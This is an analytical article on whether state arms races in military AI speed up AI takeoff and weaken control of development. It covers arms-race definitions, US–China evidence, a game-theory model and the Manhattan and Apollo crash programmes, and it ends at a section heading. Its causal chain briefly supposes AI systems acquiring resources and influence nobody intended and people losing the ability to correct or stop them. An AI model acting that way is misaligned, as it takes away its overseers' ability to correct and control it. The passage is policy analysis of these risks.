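# Arms races between states in military AI: effects on the speed of AI takeoff and on control of development

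## What a race between states is said to do to AI development

In a military artificial intelligence (AI) race, states compete to be first with AI systems powerful enough to shift the military balance. Writers usually compare it with the Cold War nuclear arms race and Moon race between the United States and the Soviet Union. Some argue that a military AI race would change how the technology develops as well as who owns it. They expect that powerful AI would arrive sooner and then improve faster, that its builders would put less effort into making it safe, and that AI systems would hold real power before anyone could reliably correct or stop them.

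These are separate causal claims, and each needs its own evidence. For instance, a state can spend heavily without getting results any earlier, and a technology can arrive early but then develop slowly.

### Origins of the idea

In a 1959 novel by Stanisław Lem, a character predicts that the nuclear arms race will turn into a contest between two ever-growing military computers. The research literature begins fifty years later with *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009), which examines how far the history of nuclear weapons is a guide to AI. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) then wrote about the arms race itself. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought worry about such a race to a much wider public, and *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) combined it with an argument about the militarisation of AI systems themselves.

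### What counts as an arms race

Political scientists use "arms race" more narrowly than everyday speech, which applies it to almost any military rivalry. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, quotes a test that Michael Wallace proposed in 1979: "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays" of two or more nations, caused by their rivalry and not by domestic factors. The nations must also have roughly comparable capabilities, and their foreign and defence policies must depend heavily on each other. Wallace considered growth abnormal by comparison with the historical rate for military budgets, which was 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. In an arms race they grow by more than 10 percent, sometimes by 20 or 25. A budget that grows by 4.5 percent a year doubles in about sixteen years, compared with about three years at 25 percent.

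Scharre applied this test in 2021 and concluded that military competition in AI was not an arms race. But the test measures budgets, which can be a poor guide under an older definition of arms races. In *Arms Races*, Huntington (1958) defined an arms race as a progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments by two states or coalitions, arising from conflicting purposes or mutual fears. He set no spending threshold, and he distinguished two kinds of arms race.

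In a quantitative race, each side adds more of the weapons or soldiers it already has, as France and Germany did with their armies between 1871 and 1914. Huntington wrote that the question that matters in such a race is "How much?" In a qualitative race, the sides replace existing weapons with better ones, and the question becomes "How soon?" The French navy had too few sailing ships to catch up with the British, but it matched them in fast steam battleships by 1858 and then began building ironclads before Britain had any.

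Qualitative races need not raise military spending, because states can fund new weapons with money they had spent on old ones. British naval expenditure fell from about £12.8 million in 1859 to under £11 million in 1867, while ironclads were replacing wooden ships of the line. Applying Wallace's growth-rate measure to those budgets would not have identified a race.

States competing over AI want a better system soon, so a sensible definition of an arms race should cover more than defence budgets. An arms race can be defined as abnormally fast growth in the military effort of two or more states, driven by their competition with each other. This keeps Wallace's criteria that growth be abnormal and that rivalry cause it, but counts scientists, computing power and political priority as well as money. The wider definition is harder to apply, because nobody has a threshold for "effort" as clear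 as 10 percent a year.

An arms race also requires rivalry, meaning that states are responding to one another. Huntington gave the example of the United States Navy, whose expansion in the 1880s and 1890s was not part of a race because it was apparently unconnected with any other power. Most investment in AI comes from companies, including the frontier labs, the firms that develop the most capable models. Rapid growth in their spending does not by itself show that any government is responding to another.

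A security dilemma, a weaker condition than an arms race, may be enough to cause trouble. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe and provoke a response. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the concept its standard form in 1978. Charles Glaser later pointed out that the harm comes from the rival's response, since it is not obvious why a state should otherwise mind making a rival less secure. Scharre offers an example from the First World War. Germany developed chemical weapons partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither side gained a significant military advantage. This can happen without abnormal growth in budgets. Scharre thinks the security dilemma describes military competition in AI much better than the arms race does.

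### Overt and secret races

Huntington considered the general availability of information a precondition for an arms race, because a government cannot adjust its armaments to a rival's without some idea of what the rival has. Its estimate can still be badly wrong. In 1914 the Germans believed that the French army had 121,000 more men than their own, while the French believed the German army had 134,000 more than theirs.

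In an overt race, rival governments publicly declare the contest and their goals, and their progress is visible. The usual model is the race to the Moon. The American government announced its goal, and anyone could see what each side had launched. The United States built the atomic bomb in secret, through the Manhattan Project, although the Soviet Union learned a great deal about it through spies. The American Moon programme and the Manhattan Project were both crash programmes, state projects that accept high cost and risk to reach a technical goal as early as possible.

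It is not obvious whether public or secret races are more dangerous. Public goals tie a government's prestige to winning and make it awkward to slow down, but they also let a rival see roughly where it stands and let scientists and legislators object. In a secret race each side has to guess at the other's progress, and the guesses of 1914 suggest which way such guesses tend to err. An AI race might combine the drawbacks of both, because its goals could be public while nobody could measure progress towards them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than aircraft and missiles, and they expect racing states to become more secretive.

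### AGI, superintelligence and takeoff

The AI that states might race for, and that causes concern, is mostly much more general than the software that steers a drone. Shulman and Armstrong made this point early, noting that a state slightly behind in drone warfare can still deter its rival with older weapons, including nuclear ones.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Authors differ on how capable it must be. Rendall and colleagues require performance that matches the most competent humans, and they note that a few writers think AGI is already here. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. In many accounts, AI research connects AGI to superintelligence. Once AI systems can do that research, they help build better systems, which do the research better still. A rapid run of such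 improvement is called an intelligence explosion. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production before they change an economy or an army.

Takeoff is the transition from AI that can automate AI research to AI far beyond human experts, and takeoff speed is how quickly this happens. A timeline is the time from now until AI reaches a given level. Popular discussion often uses "AI is coming faster" to mean both shorter timelines and faster takeoff.

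A forecast can bring takeoff closer while hardly changing how long it lasts, as in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group uses two milestones that roughly mark where takeoff begins and ends. The first is the Automated Coder, reached when a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The second is top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the update, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his median date for top-expert-dominating AI also came forward by about a year and a half.

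*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the opposite case, in which the start of takeoff is fixed and only its length varies. In this economic model, three competing companies progress from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI. This takes 18 months when they race, a figure that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. When a common rule limits how much computing power each company puts into making AI more capable, the model gives 69 months.

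Kokotajlo's spring dates are out of date. By November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, expected in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Together, these forecasts imply a sizeable chance that the two milestones would be less than a year apart.

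An earlier start removes years in which governments could write rules and researchers could study weaker systems, while a faster takeoff removes months in which the dangerous systems exist and people can examine them directly. Some of those months may matter much more than others. In Gan's full-speed case, AI covers the first half of the distance in about 15 months and the second half in about 3, and Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in those last 3 months. That is a modelling choice, not a measurement, but it explains why people who worry about takeoff care so much about its final months.

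### Decisive advantage and control

The hope of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, would make this race worth running at great risk. A lead of a few months rarely matters in ordinary arms competition, but according to Shulman and Armstrong it could matter enormously during an intelligence explosion, because a few months of very fast progress might leave the follower many technological generations behind.

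The expectation that AI will give one state a decisive advantage breaks sharply with older arms race theory. Huntington compared a qualitative race to a series of hundred-yard dashes, each from a fresh starting line, and thought that rapid innovation pulls rivals towards equality. He wrote that states always fear an opponent will make a decisive breakthrough, but that the fear had "virtually no basis in recent experience". The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States and a hydrogen bomb ten months after. Rivals catch up partly through diffusion, the spread of a leader's methods to its followers through publication, imitation, staff movement or spying. Anyone who expects AI to yield a decisive advantage has to explain why rivals would not catch up again, and the usual explanation is that takeoff would be faster than diffusion.

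A race is said to endanger controlled development, in which people can test, correct, slow or stop a system before it gains more capability or authority. The extreme failure is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their aims. A government that skips its tests but gets lucky gives up controlled development without losing control. Keeping control also does not guarantee a good outcome for everyone else, since a state that controls a superintelligence could use it to impose a permanent dictatorship.

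### The claim in five links

With these terms in place, the claim becomes a chain of five links.

1. Rivalry raises effort. Each state puts more money, people and computing power into AI than it would have done without the other. If it would have spent the same anyway, for the sake of economic growth or at the urging of its own industry, this link fails.
2. Effort shortens timelines. The extra resources bring AGI closer. They do so only if the obstacles are of a kind that resources can remove.
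3. Effort also speeds takeoff. States keep pushing after AI can automate AI research, and the passage to superintelligence takes less time than it otherwise would.
4. Haste reduces safety work. Developers test less, or move researchers and computing power from safety to capability, because a rival might use the delay.
5. AI systems get or seek power early. Officials hand over decisions to keep pace with a rival's machines, or the systems themselves acquire resources and influence that nobody meant them to have.

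The links in this chain do not all depend on one another, so later ones may hold even if an early one is weak. More effort might shorten timelines without affecting takeoff, as in the forecast of spring 2026. Safety work might also suffer where no race exists by Wallace's standard, because a government that merely believes it is behind has a motive to hurry. Scharre, who denied that there was an AI arms race, still warned that the perception of one could lead militaries to field systems they had not properly tested.

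The realistic alternative to an arms race is commercial competition, since frontier labs already compete hard for customers and prestige. In Gan's model, companies get through takeoff in 18 months without any state involvement. Fast progress and thin safety work are therefore poor evidence by themselves for the claim about a race between states. The evidence has to show what rivalry between governments adds to the commercial competition.

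## Whether the United States and China are racing, and for what

Americans who say their country is in an AI race with China may mean any of three contests. A country can compete hard in one and barely in another, so evidence about one is a poor guide to the others.

| Contest | Who competes | Who pays | How to tell who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fielding military AI | Armed forces and their suppliers | Taxpayers, through defence budgets | Systems in service and results in combat |
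| Leading in commercial AI | Companies, with help from governments | Investors and customers | Sales, adoption, and how much of the world uses a country's chips and models |
| Reaching superintelligence first | A few frontier labs, and perhaps states | Mostly private investors so far | No agreed measure; people watch what models can do and how much computing power each side has |

Fears about takeoff and loss of control mostly concern superintelligence. The military and commercial contests are relevant because they supply money, chips and motives for building it.

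### Fielding military AI

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre concluded that there was no AI arms race. He relied on a Bloomberg Government estimate that the US Department of Defense had put $5 billion into AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget, though he accepted that such estimates were crude. Narrower counts are lower. According to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, the department's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. It grew about 31 percent a year, far above Wallace's 10 percent, but Wallace's figure applies to whole military budgets, and a small item can grow very fast without straining the overall budget.

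AI still made up only roughly 1 percent of the defence budget in October 2025, Scharre estimated in an interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez. He described the contest with China as an "adoption competition". He thinks that working out how to use a military technology matters more than getting it first or even having the best version of it, as with tanks and aeroplanes. If he is right, a state gains less from hurrying than talk of a race suggests.

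In April 2026 the Pentagon requested $1.5 trillion for fiscal year 2027, which began that October. This was 42 percent more than the previous year's budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) reported that the request included $53.6 billion for autonomy, drone platforms and logistics under attack. A year earlier the Pentagon had sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems. The largest increase was for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office created in 2025 that works with companies to test drones and the software that coordinates them. Its funding would rise about 240-fold, from $225.9 million to as much as $54.6 billion.

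Congress has been unwilling to grant most of this. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that only $1 billion of the group's money was in the regular budget. The rest depended on a separate $350 billion bill under reconciliation, which lets budget measures pass both chambers by a simple majority. Defense One's *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (2026) reported that by August none of the defence committees that had finished their drafts had addressed that proposal. Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) reported that in November Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said a bill of that size was "not going to happen".

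The House Appropriations Committee offered the drone group $1 billion. The group may get more, because the Senate's bill moves nearly $69 billion of the one-time money into the regular budget and lists drones among its priorities, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. The government can also be slow to use the money Congress grants. In the Senate committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, senators complained that the government had committed only half of the 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress passed it.

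Wallace's test is inconclusive for these budgets. The committees have mostly accepted a regular defence budget of $1.1 trillion. Before adjusting for inflation, that is about 28 percent above the regular budget for 2026 but only about 9 percent above all the defence funding Congress provided that year, by Defense One's figures. The Senate committee calls its recommendation the largest annual sum for defence in American history in real terms, but also notes that it is 3.22 percent of national output, well below the Cold War average.

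It is also hard to say how much of the growth comes from rivalry with China. China is first on the Senate committee's list of adversaries, and the drone group took over an earlier programme that aimed to buy thousands of cheap drones, particularly for the Pacific. But Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped present the drone request, pointed to the fighting in Ukraine, and lawmakers want to replenish munitions after the war with Iran. Some of this growth would probably have come without any Chinese AI programme. Drone budgets are also a loose guide to AI spending, because people still steer most of the drones in Ukraine by remote control, as Scharre told Rodriguez.

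How a country organises its armed forces may be a better sign of its intent than how much it spends. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would give autonomous systems their own combatant command, one of the top headquarters of the American armed forces, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). The proposal fits Scharre's idea of a competition over adoption.

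An arms race in Wallace's sense would require China's military budget to be growing abnormally too, and for the same reason. American budgets don't show whether it is, and some claims about Chinese spending have come from people with a commercial interest. For example, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which has had large Pentagon contracts, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more on AI than the United States.

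### Leading in commercial AI

Private spending is far larger than any of these military AI budgets. American companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres, according to Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited in Transformer. Scharre argued in 2021 that counting private money would further weaken the case for an arms race, since most of it does not go into weapons. His argument is convincing if military AI means drones and targeting software, but less so if general-purpose models come to decide the military balance, because a company's data centres would then be part of its country's military potential. Much of the disagreement over whether there is an arms race comes from these different views of what counts as military AI.

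States have good reasons to want commercial leadership even if they never build an AI weapon. Scharre compares AI to industrialisation. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, and grew by only 7 percent in Russia, which did not. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land. But a lead of this kind builds up over decades, so it is a poor model for a race to superintelligence, in which a few months might matter.

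American policy on the commercial contest has had conflicting aims. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo describes how policy before and after October 2022 came to combine support for American companies pursuing AGI with efforts to slow China down. The main tool was export controls, which restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. President Trump's adviser David Sacks defined victory differently, as the world running on American technology. By that definition, selling chips abroad is a way of winning. The government has since allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under some conditions.

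Rendall and colleagues take the loosening of chip controls as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were racing. That seems right for a race to superintelligence, since most American labs think such a race depends on computing power. Loosening the controls would make sense in a contest for customers.

China competes openly for commercial leadership. In 2017 its State Council, the country's cabinet, set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. China's later AI+ Initiative focuses on spreading AI across industries to strengthen the economy and cope with demographic change. According to Brookings, Chinese policymakers and companies are running several AI races at once, over model efficiency, adoption and use in the physical world. China is also trying to build nearly every part of the semiconductor supply chain at home.

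### Reaching superintelligence first

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which can only advise Congress, made an early official call for a state race to AGI. It recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The idea was in line with thinking in Washington, where, according to Transformer, many people in policy circles came to believe after the release of ChatGPT that AGI was close, that takeoff would be fast and that the first country to reach it would gain lasting dominance.

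The Trump administration still describes AI as a race but has been less clear about its goal. Its AI Action Plan of 2025 opens by declaring a race for "global dominance in AI", and is largely about removing regulation, building infrastructure and getting government departments, especially the Pentagon, to buy AI faster. Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. Yet Sriram Krishnan, one of the White House's AI advisers, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that had been "effectively proven wrong". His judgement looks weak beside the forecasts of November 2026, but it shows that an administration can talk constantly about a race without agreeing on the goal.

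There is less evidence that the Chinese state is racing to superintelligence. China's AI+ Initiative does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. The country's 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, includes only a cautious promise to "explore development paths" for general AI. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests wide use more than a single breakthrough.

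Funding also suggests that China is not racing to AGI. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company whose chief executive does talk of reaching AGI, raised around $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. The Chinese government also has not made a concerted move to centralize control of the country's computing power, a step Transformer considers necessary for any serious state effort to build AGI. In September 2025, The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* had already called the story of an escalating AGI race powerful but misleading.

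The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, takes the opposite view in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*. It argues that Beijing is pursuing both AGI and the spread of useful AI in a single state-directed project. It cites the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025 and Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, who called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal.

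Wu's words are weak evidence about the government, since American executives say similar things and nobody takes them to be stating White House policy. Jamestown's broader argument is harder to dismiss. A country that builds chips, power stations and large models for its factories is also building much of what an AGI programme would need, so a plan like AI+ is consistent with either industrial aims or a race to AGI. Behaviour that makes sense only for a country in a race would be better evidence. Rendall and colleagues look for the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and do not see them at that level. Chinese companies still release capable open-source models, and CNAS (2026) lists the regulation of these models among the questions facing American policy. Rendall and colleagues note that they are judging by China's public conduct. A small secret project could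 exist, though one that needed a large share of China's advanced chips would be harder to hide.

According to Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, one reason China is not visibly racing is that its labs have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so it would make little sense for them to bet everything on scale. Others doubt the American approach itself. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao argue that true AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

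These explanations lead to different forecasts. If a shortage of chips is holding China back, a better supply could quickly start a race. If Chinese officials see AI as much like electricity, more chips would mostly lead to more AI in factories. Nobody has separated the two effects, and both probably play a part.

Other countries may be competing too. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. Most were presumably far from the frontier, but an agreement between the United States and China would not cover everyone who wants AGI.

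It is also uncertain what the first country to build AGI would gain. *Superpowers and AGI*, a 2026 report by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes ways the United States or China might gain or lose power as AGI emerges. If Scharre is right about adoption, a country might build AGI first and still fall behind a rival that used it better. In a fast takeoff, however, the rival might not have time to adopt anything. The value of building AGI first therefore depends heavily on takeoff speed, which neither government knows.

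### Who promotes the race story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, thinks the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He and three co-authors have studied how technology companies use this story. The Transformer article, by one of the co-authors, gives many of their examples.

In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to compete with it. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models, said the bill would let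 China take the lead. OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal.

The story could still be true even if some people have a motive to exaggerate it, and the Transformer article concedes that some who tell it sincerely believe it. Companies also use it to argue for opposite policies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has cited the danger of China building powerful AI first as a reason for tighter export controls, while Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world. The story's usefulness to different sides helps to explain why it is so common in Washington, but is little evidence about China. Transformer is itself connected to this dispute, as the article discloses, because its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also paid for think tanks that helped to shape the Biden administration's policy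 towards China.

Rendall and colleagues see a resemblance between claims of an AI race with China and earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and something to gain overstated a foreign threat. One such case was the supposed missile gap of the late 1950s. AI companies are well placed to do the same, because they know more than most legislators about what their models can do and how close their competitors are.

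Officials who insist that the race is real often have good evidence for a different, commercial contest. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard. China certainly wants influence over standards and markets, but that does not show that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first.

### How a false belief can start a race

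Suppose two states each most want both to hold back, but would rather race than hold back alone. As an illustration, each gets 4 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. A state that races alone gets 3, because it gains a lead but takes on the risks of haste, and a state that holds back alone gets 0.

This game has two Nash equilibria, sets of choices from which neither player gains by changing its own choice alone. In one, both states hold back, and in the other, both race. Which one occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do. If a state thinks its rival will race with probability *p*, racing is worth 2*p* + 3(1 − *p*) points on average and holding back is worth 4(1 − *p*). Racing is the better choice when *p* is above one third, so a state can have reason to race even if it thinks its rival will probably hold back.

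The rival then sees a real race and speeds up too, which the first government takes as proof that it was right. This can happen even if nobody lies and neither side wants a race.

Claims that the winner will gain a decisive advantage make a race more likely. If a state that holds back alone loses 6 points instead of scoring zero, racing becomes its better choice once *p*, the probability that its rival races, passes one ninth. Two common claims therefore reinforce each other. The claim that China is racing raises the American estimate of *p*, and the claim that the winner will dominate the world lowers the value of *p* at which racing looks sensible. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made both claims in his widely read 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would come to recognize the importance of AGI.

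A mistaken belief of this sort is hard to correct. AI progress is difficult to measure from outside, and a rival that responds to a threat by becoming more secretive hides some of the evidence that might have reassured everyone. People who favour caution also lose influence at home. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the American AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant remarked that the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

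Wrongly dismissing the idea of a race would also be harmful. If China were racing in secret and the American government did not believe it, the United States would be holding back alone, which is its worst outcome in the game. The model gives governments no reason to assume that a rival is harmless, but it does give them a strong reason to find out what the rival is doing before they act on claims about a race.

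Americans have talked about an AI race with China since 2017, but so far the talk has not clearly caused one. China still shows no obvious sign of a state rush to build superintelligence, and by 2026 the two governments were reportedly considering official talks on AI. Rendall and colleagues claim only that Beijing may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race takes hold. Chinese officials may have discounted much of the talk as sales talk or campaign rhetoric, but they would find it much harder to discount an American crash programme.

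## How crash programmes shortened earlier projects

An American crash programme in AI would worry Chinese officials partly because two earlier crash programmes succeeded. The Manhattan Project tested an atomic bomb about two and a half years after President Roosevelt approved full-scale plants. Apollo astronauts landed on the Moon eight years after President Kennedy set the goal. Both cases support the claim that rivalry between states can speed up technological development.

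### Building the bomb before the science was finished

In 1939 Albert Einstein warned Roosevelt that Germany might be working on a bomb, but the American government did little for two years. It first spent money on the problem in February 1940, when it provided $6,000, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history (Gosling 2010). In May 1941 a committee of American scientists thought a bomb would take until at least 1945. Two months later a British committee argued that one could be ready in about two years, and in December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. By the spring of 1942 the project was well funded but very short of time.

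The hardest task was making the explosive. A bomb needed either plutonium, which had to come from a nuclear reactor, or uranium-235, which makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest. In May 1942 the project's leaders had three ways of separating uranium and one of making plutonium. They could not tell which would work, so they recommended pursuing all four. In November they dropped the centrifuge, whose parts kept failing in trials, and took the other three methods straight to full scale.

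Parallel work of this kind saves time when nobody knows which method is best. Suppose three methods each take two years to try and each have an even chance of working. Trying all three at once takes two years instead of up to six, with an 87.5 percent chance that at least one works (1 − 0.5³), but the programme must also pay for the methods that fail. The uranium plants turned out to be more useful together than any would have been alone. According to the National Park Service's *Enriching Uranium*, one plant raised the share of uranium-235 to 0.9 percent, a second raised it to as much as 23 percent, and a third to as much as 90 percent.

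The Manhattan Project overlapped stages that engineers normally complete in order. A company would usually run a small pilot plant, learn from its faults and then design the full-scale version. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project from September 1942, froze designs while the research behind them was unfinished. He gave the physicists in Chicago a week to agree on a reactor design, on the principle that even a wrong decision was better than none. On 1 December 1942, he told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium works, one day before Enrico Fermi's team achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

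The Manhattan Project later lost some of the time it had saved. When the electromagnetic uranium plant started up in late 1943, its tanks leaked, welds failed and magnets short-circuited. Groves shut down the first unit in December, and the first four units did not run together until April 1944, four months late.

The plutonium reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, nearly failed too. In September 1944 it ran for a few hours and then lost power, because a by-product of the reaction was absorbing neutrons. DuPont's engineers had installed many spare fuel tubes, though scientists had objected that this was too cautious, and filling them with extra fuel overcame the problem. Without the spare tubes, the rush to build would probably have delayed the project far longer.

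Groves needed priority as well as money, because some materials and skilled workers were hard to get in wartime at any price. Copper was so scarce that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind the magnets. In late 1944 James Conant, one of the project's scientific leaders, hired every civilian machinist he could find and moved scientists from other sites to the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos.

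Haydn Belfield suggests in *Are you really in a race?* that the Manhattan Project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade, since such spending would have been harder to justify in peacetime. That estimate is difficult to test. Physicists in several countries knew about fission by 1939, and the Soviet Union, helped by its spies, had a bomb by 1949. It seems safe to say the project saved several years, but a full decade is harder to defend.

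### A deadline for the Moon

Before there was a race to the Moon, NASA, the American space agency, planned to land there "beyond 1970", according to a December 1959 schedule cited in Logsdon's *Project Apollo*. President Eisenhower found the projected cost unreasonable and left Apollo out of his last budget, and in March 1961 President Kennedy declined to put it back. On 12 April the Soviet Union sent Yuri Gagarin into orbit. Six weeks later Kennedy asked Congress to commit to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. Congress soon gave NASA a budget 89 percent larger than the previous year's.

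Kennedy asked his advisers for a contest the United States could win. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun recommended a Moon landing because it would require a rocket ten times better than anything the Soviet Union had, so the Soviet lead would give it little advantage.

Gagarin's flight changed the politics of a Moon landing much more than the engineering. Two months earlier, a NASA group led by George Low had concluded that a landing was possible between 1968 and 1971 without any invention or breakthrough. The race with the Soviet Union led the US government to fund this plan and set a deadline. Without the race, Americans might have reached the Moon some years later, or not at all.

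The deadline also changed how NASA tested its rockets. Engineers usually flew a new first stage under dummy upper stages, and added a live second stage only once the first had worked in flight. In October 1963 George Mueller, who ran NASA's human spaceflight programme, ordered the Saturn V to fly complete on its first launch (*Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule*, 1963). He later told Air & Space's *A&S Interview* that von Braun's staff had tried to convince his superior that the idea was foolish. The first Saturn V flew successfully in November 1967, and the third carried astronauts around the Moon. The change saved at least several months.

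Even with a deadline to meet, NASA spent nearly eighteen months deciding how to reach the Moon, and the studies took over a million hours of work. It chose to send a small lander down from a larger craft in lunar orbit, which let a single Saturn V launch the whole mission. Von Braun had favoured a different method, but came to believe that this one gave the best chance of meeting the deadline.

### Money and a clear goal

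Both programmes were expensive, but neither took a very large share of the American economy. The figures below come from *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine 2009), a comparison written for Congress.

| Programme | Total cost in 2008 dollars | Peak share of federal spending | Peak share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | $22 billion | 1.0% | 0.4% |
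| Apollo, 1960–73 | $98 billion | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Energy research, 1974–2008 | $118 billion | 0.5% | 0.1% |

NASA's spending peaked at 5.3 percent of the federal budget in 1965, according to *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*. This often-quoted figure covers all of NASA's work, including its scientific satellites. The number of people working for NASA's contractors rose about tenfold between 1960 and 1965, to 376,700.

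Most people consider energy research less successful than Apollo, although it cost more in total and, between 1975 and 1980, received about as much per year as Apollo did on average. Stine points out that the bomb and the Moon landing were single, definite goals with the government as the only customer. Energy researchers were supposed to diversify supplies, protect the environment and produce something companies could sell, and these aims sometimes conflicted. A rival can help to supply a clear goal, but only if there is something definite to achieve before the rival does.

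### What haste cost

Some of the risks fell on people who knew nothing about them. Arthur Compton, who led the Manhattan Project's reactor research, had the first reactor built under the stands of a sports ground in Chicago without telling Groves or the committee that supervised the work. Groves and the committee took several days to satisfy themselves that it was not very dangerous, then let him continue.

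The worst American accident of the Moon race was a fire on 27 January 1967 that killed the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee during a launch rehearsal for Apollo 1. Their cabin contained pure oxygen at high pressure and much flammable material, and its hatch opened inwards, so they could not get out. They were in an early version of the spacecraft, and *Command Modules and Program Changes* explains that Kennedy's deadline had not left time to finish and test this version before starting on its successor.

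Investigators found poor design and workmanship, and a failure to see that the rehearsal was dangerous. Haste probably contributed, but so did overconfidence. NASA had used pure oxygen in its earlier spacecraft without a fatal fire.

After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA did not fly astronauts for 21 months. It fitted the spacecraft with a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, removed much of the flammable material and filled the cabin with a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen on the launch pad. NASA could still meet Kennedy's deadline because it had been aiming for a first landing attempt in late 1967, two years early. It also kept testing rockets without crews during the delay, and later dropped some of the flights it had planned before a landing.

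Three months after the fire, the Soviet Union launched Vladimir Komarov in Soyuz 1, although earlier Soyuz test flights without crews had gone badly. One solar panel failed to open, and Komarov died when the parachute failed on the way down. The Soviet Union did not fly another cosmonaut for 18 months, while engineers redesigned the parachute system and tested the craft several times without a crew.

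The N1, the Soviet rocket meant to carry cosmonauts to the Moon, failed on all four of its launches between 1969 and 1972. The second launch destroyed the pad less than three weeks before Apollo 11 landed. Like the Saturn V, the N1 flew with all its stages live, but the Americans had first fired complete Saturn V stages on the ground. To save time and money, the Soviet programme had not built a test stand for the N1's thirty-engine first stage, so it used launches to find faults that the Americans could find on the ground. Soviet engineers later developed engines that they could test and then fly, but the government cancelled the programme before they could use them.

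Skipping a test is less dangerous when engineers can get the same information in another way. The history of the N1, the Soviet Moon rocket, suggests that skipping a test can also take longer than running it, which matters even to a government that cares only about winning. The United States and the Soviet Union both stopped crewed flights for well over a year after astronauts or cosmonauts died, so long safety delays are possible during a race. But these delays came after the deaths had made the dangers obvious.

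### When secrecy and duplication slow things down

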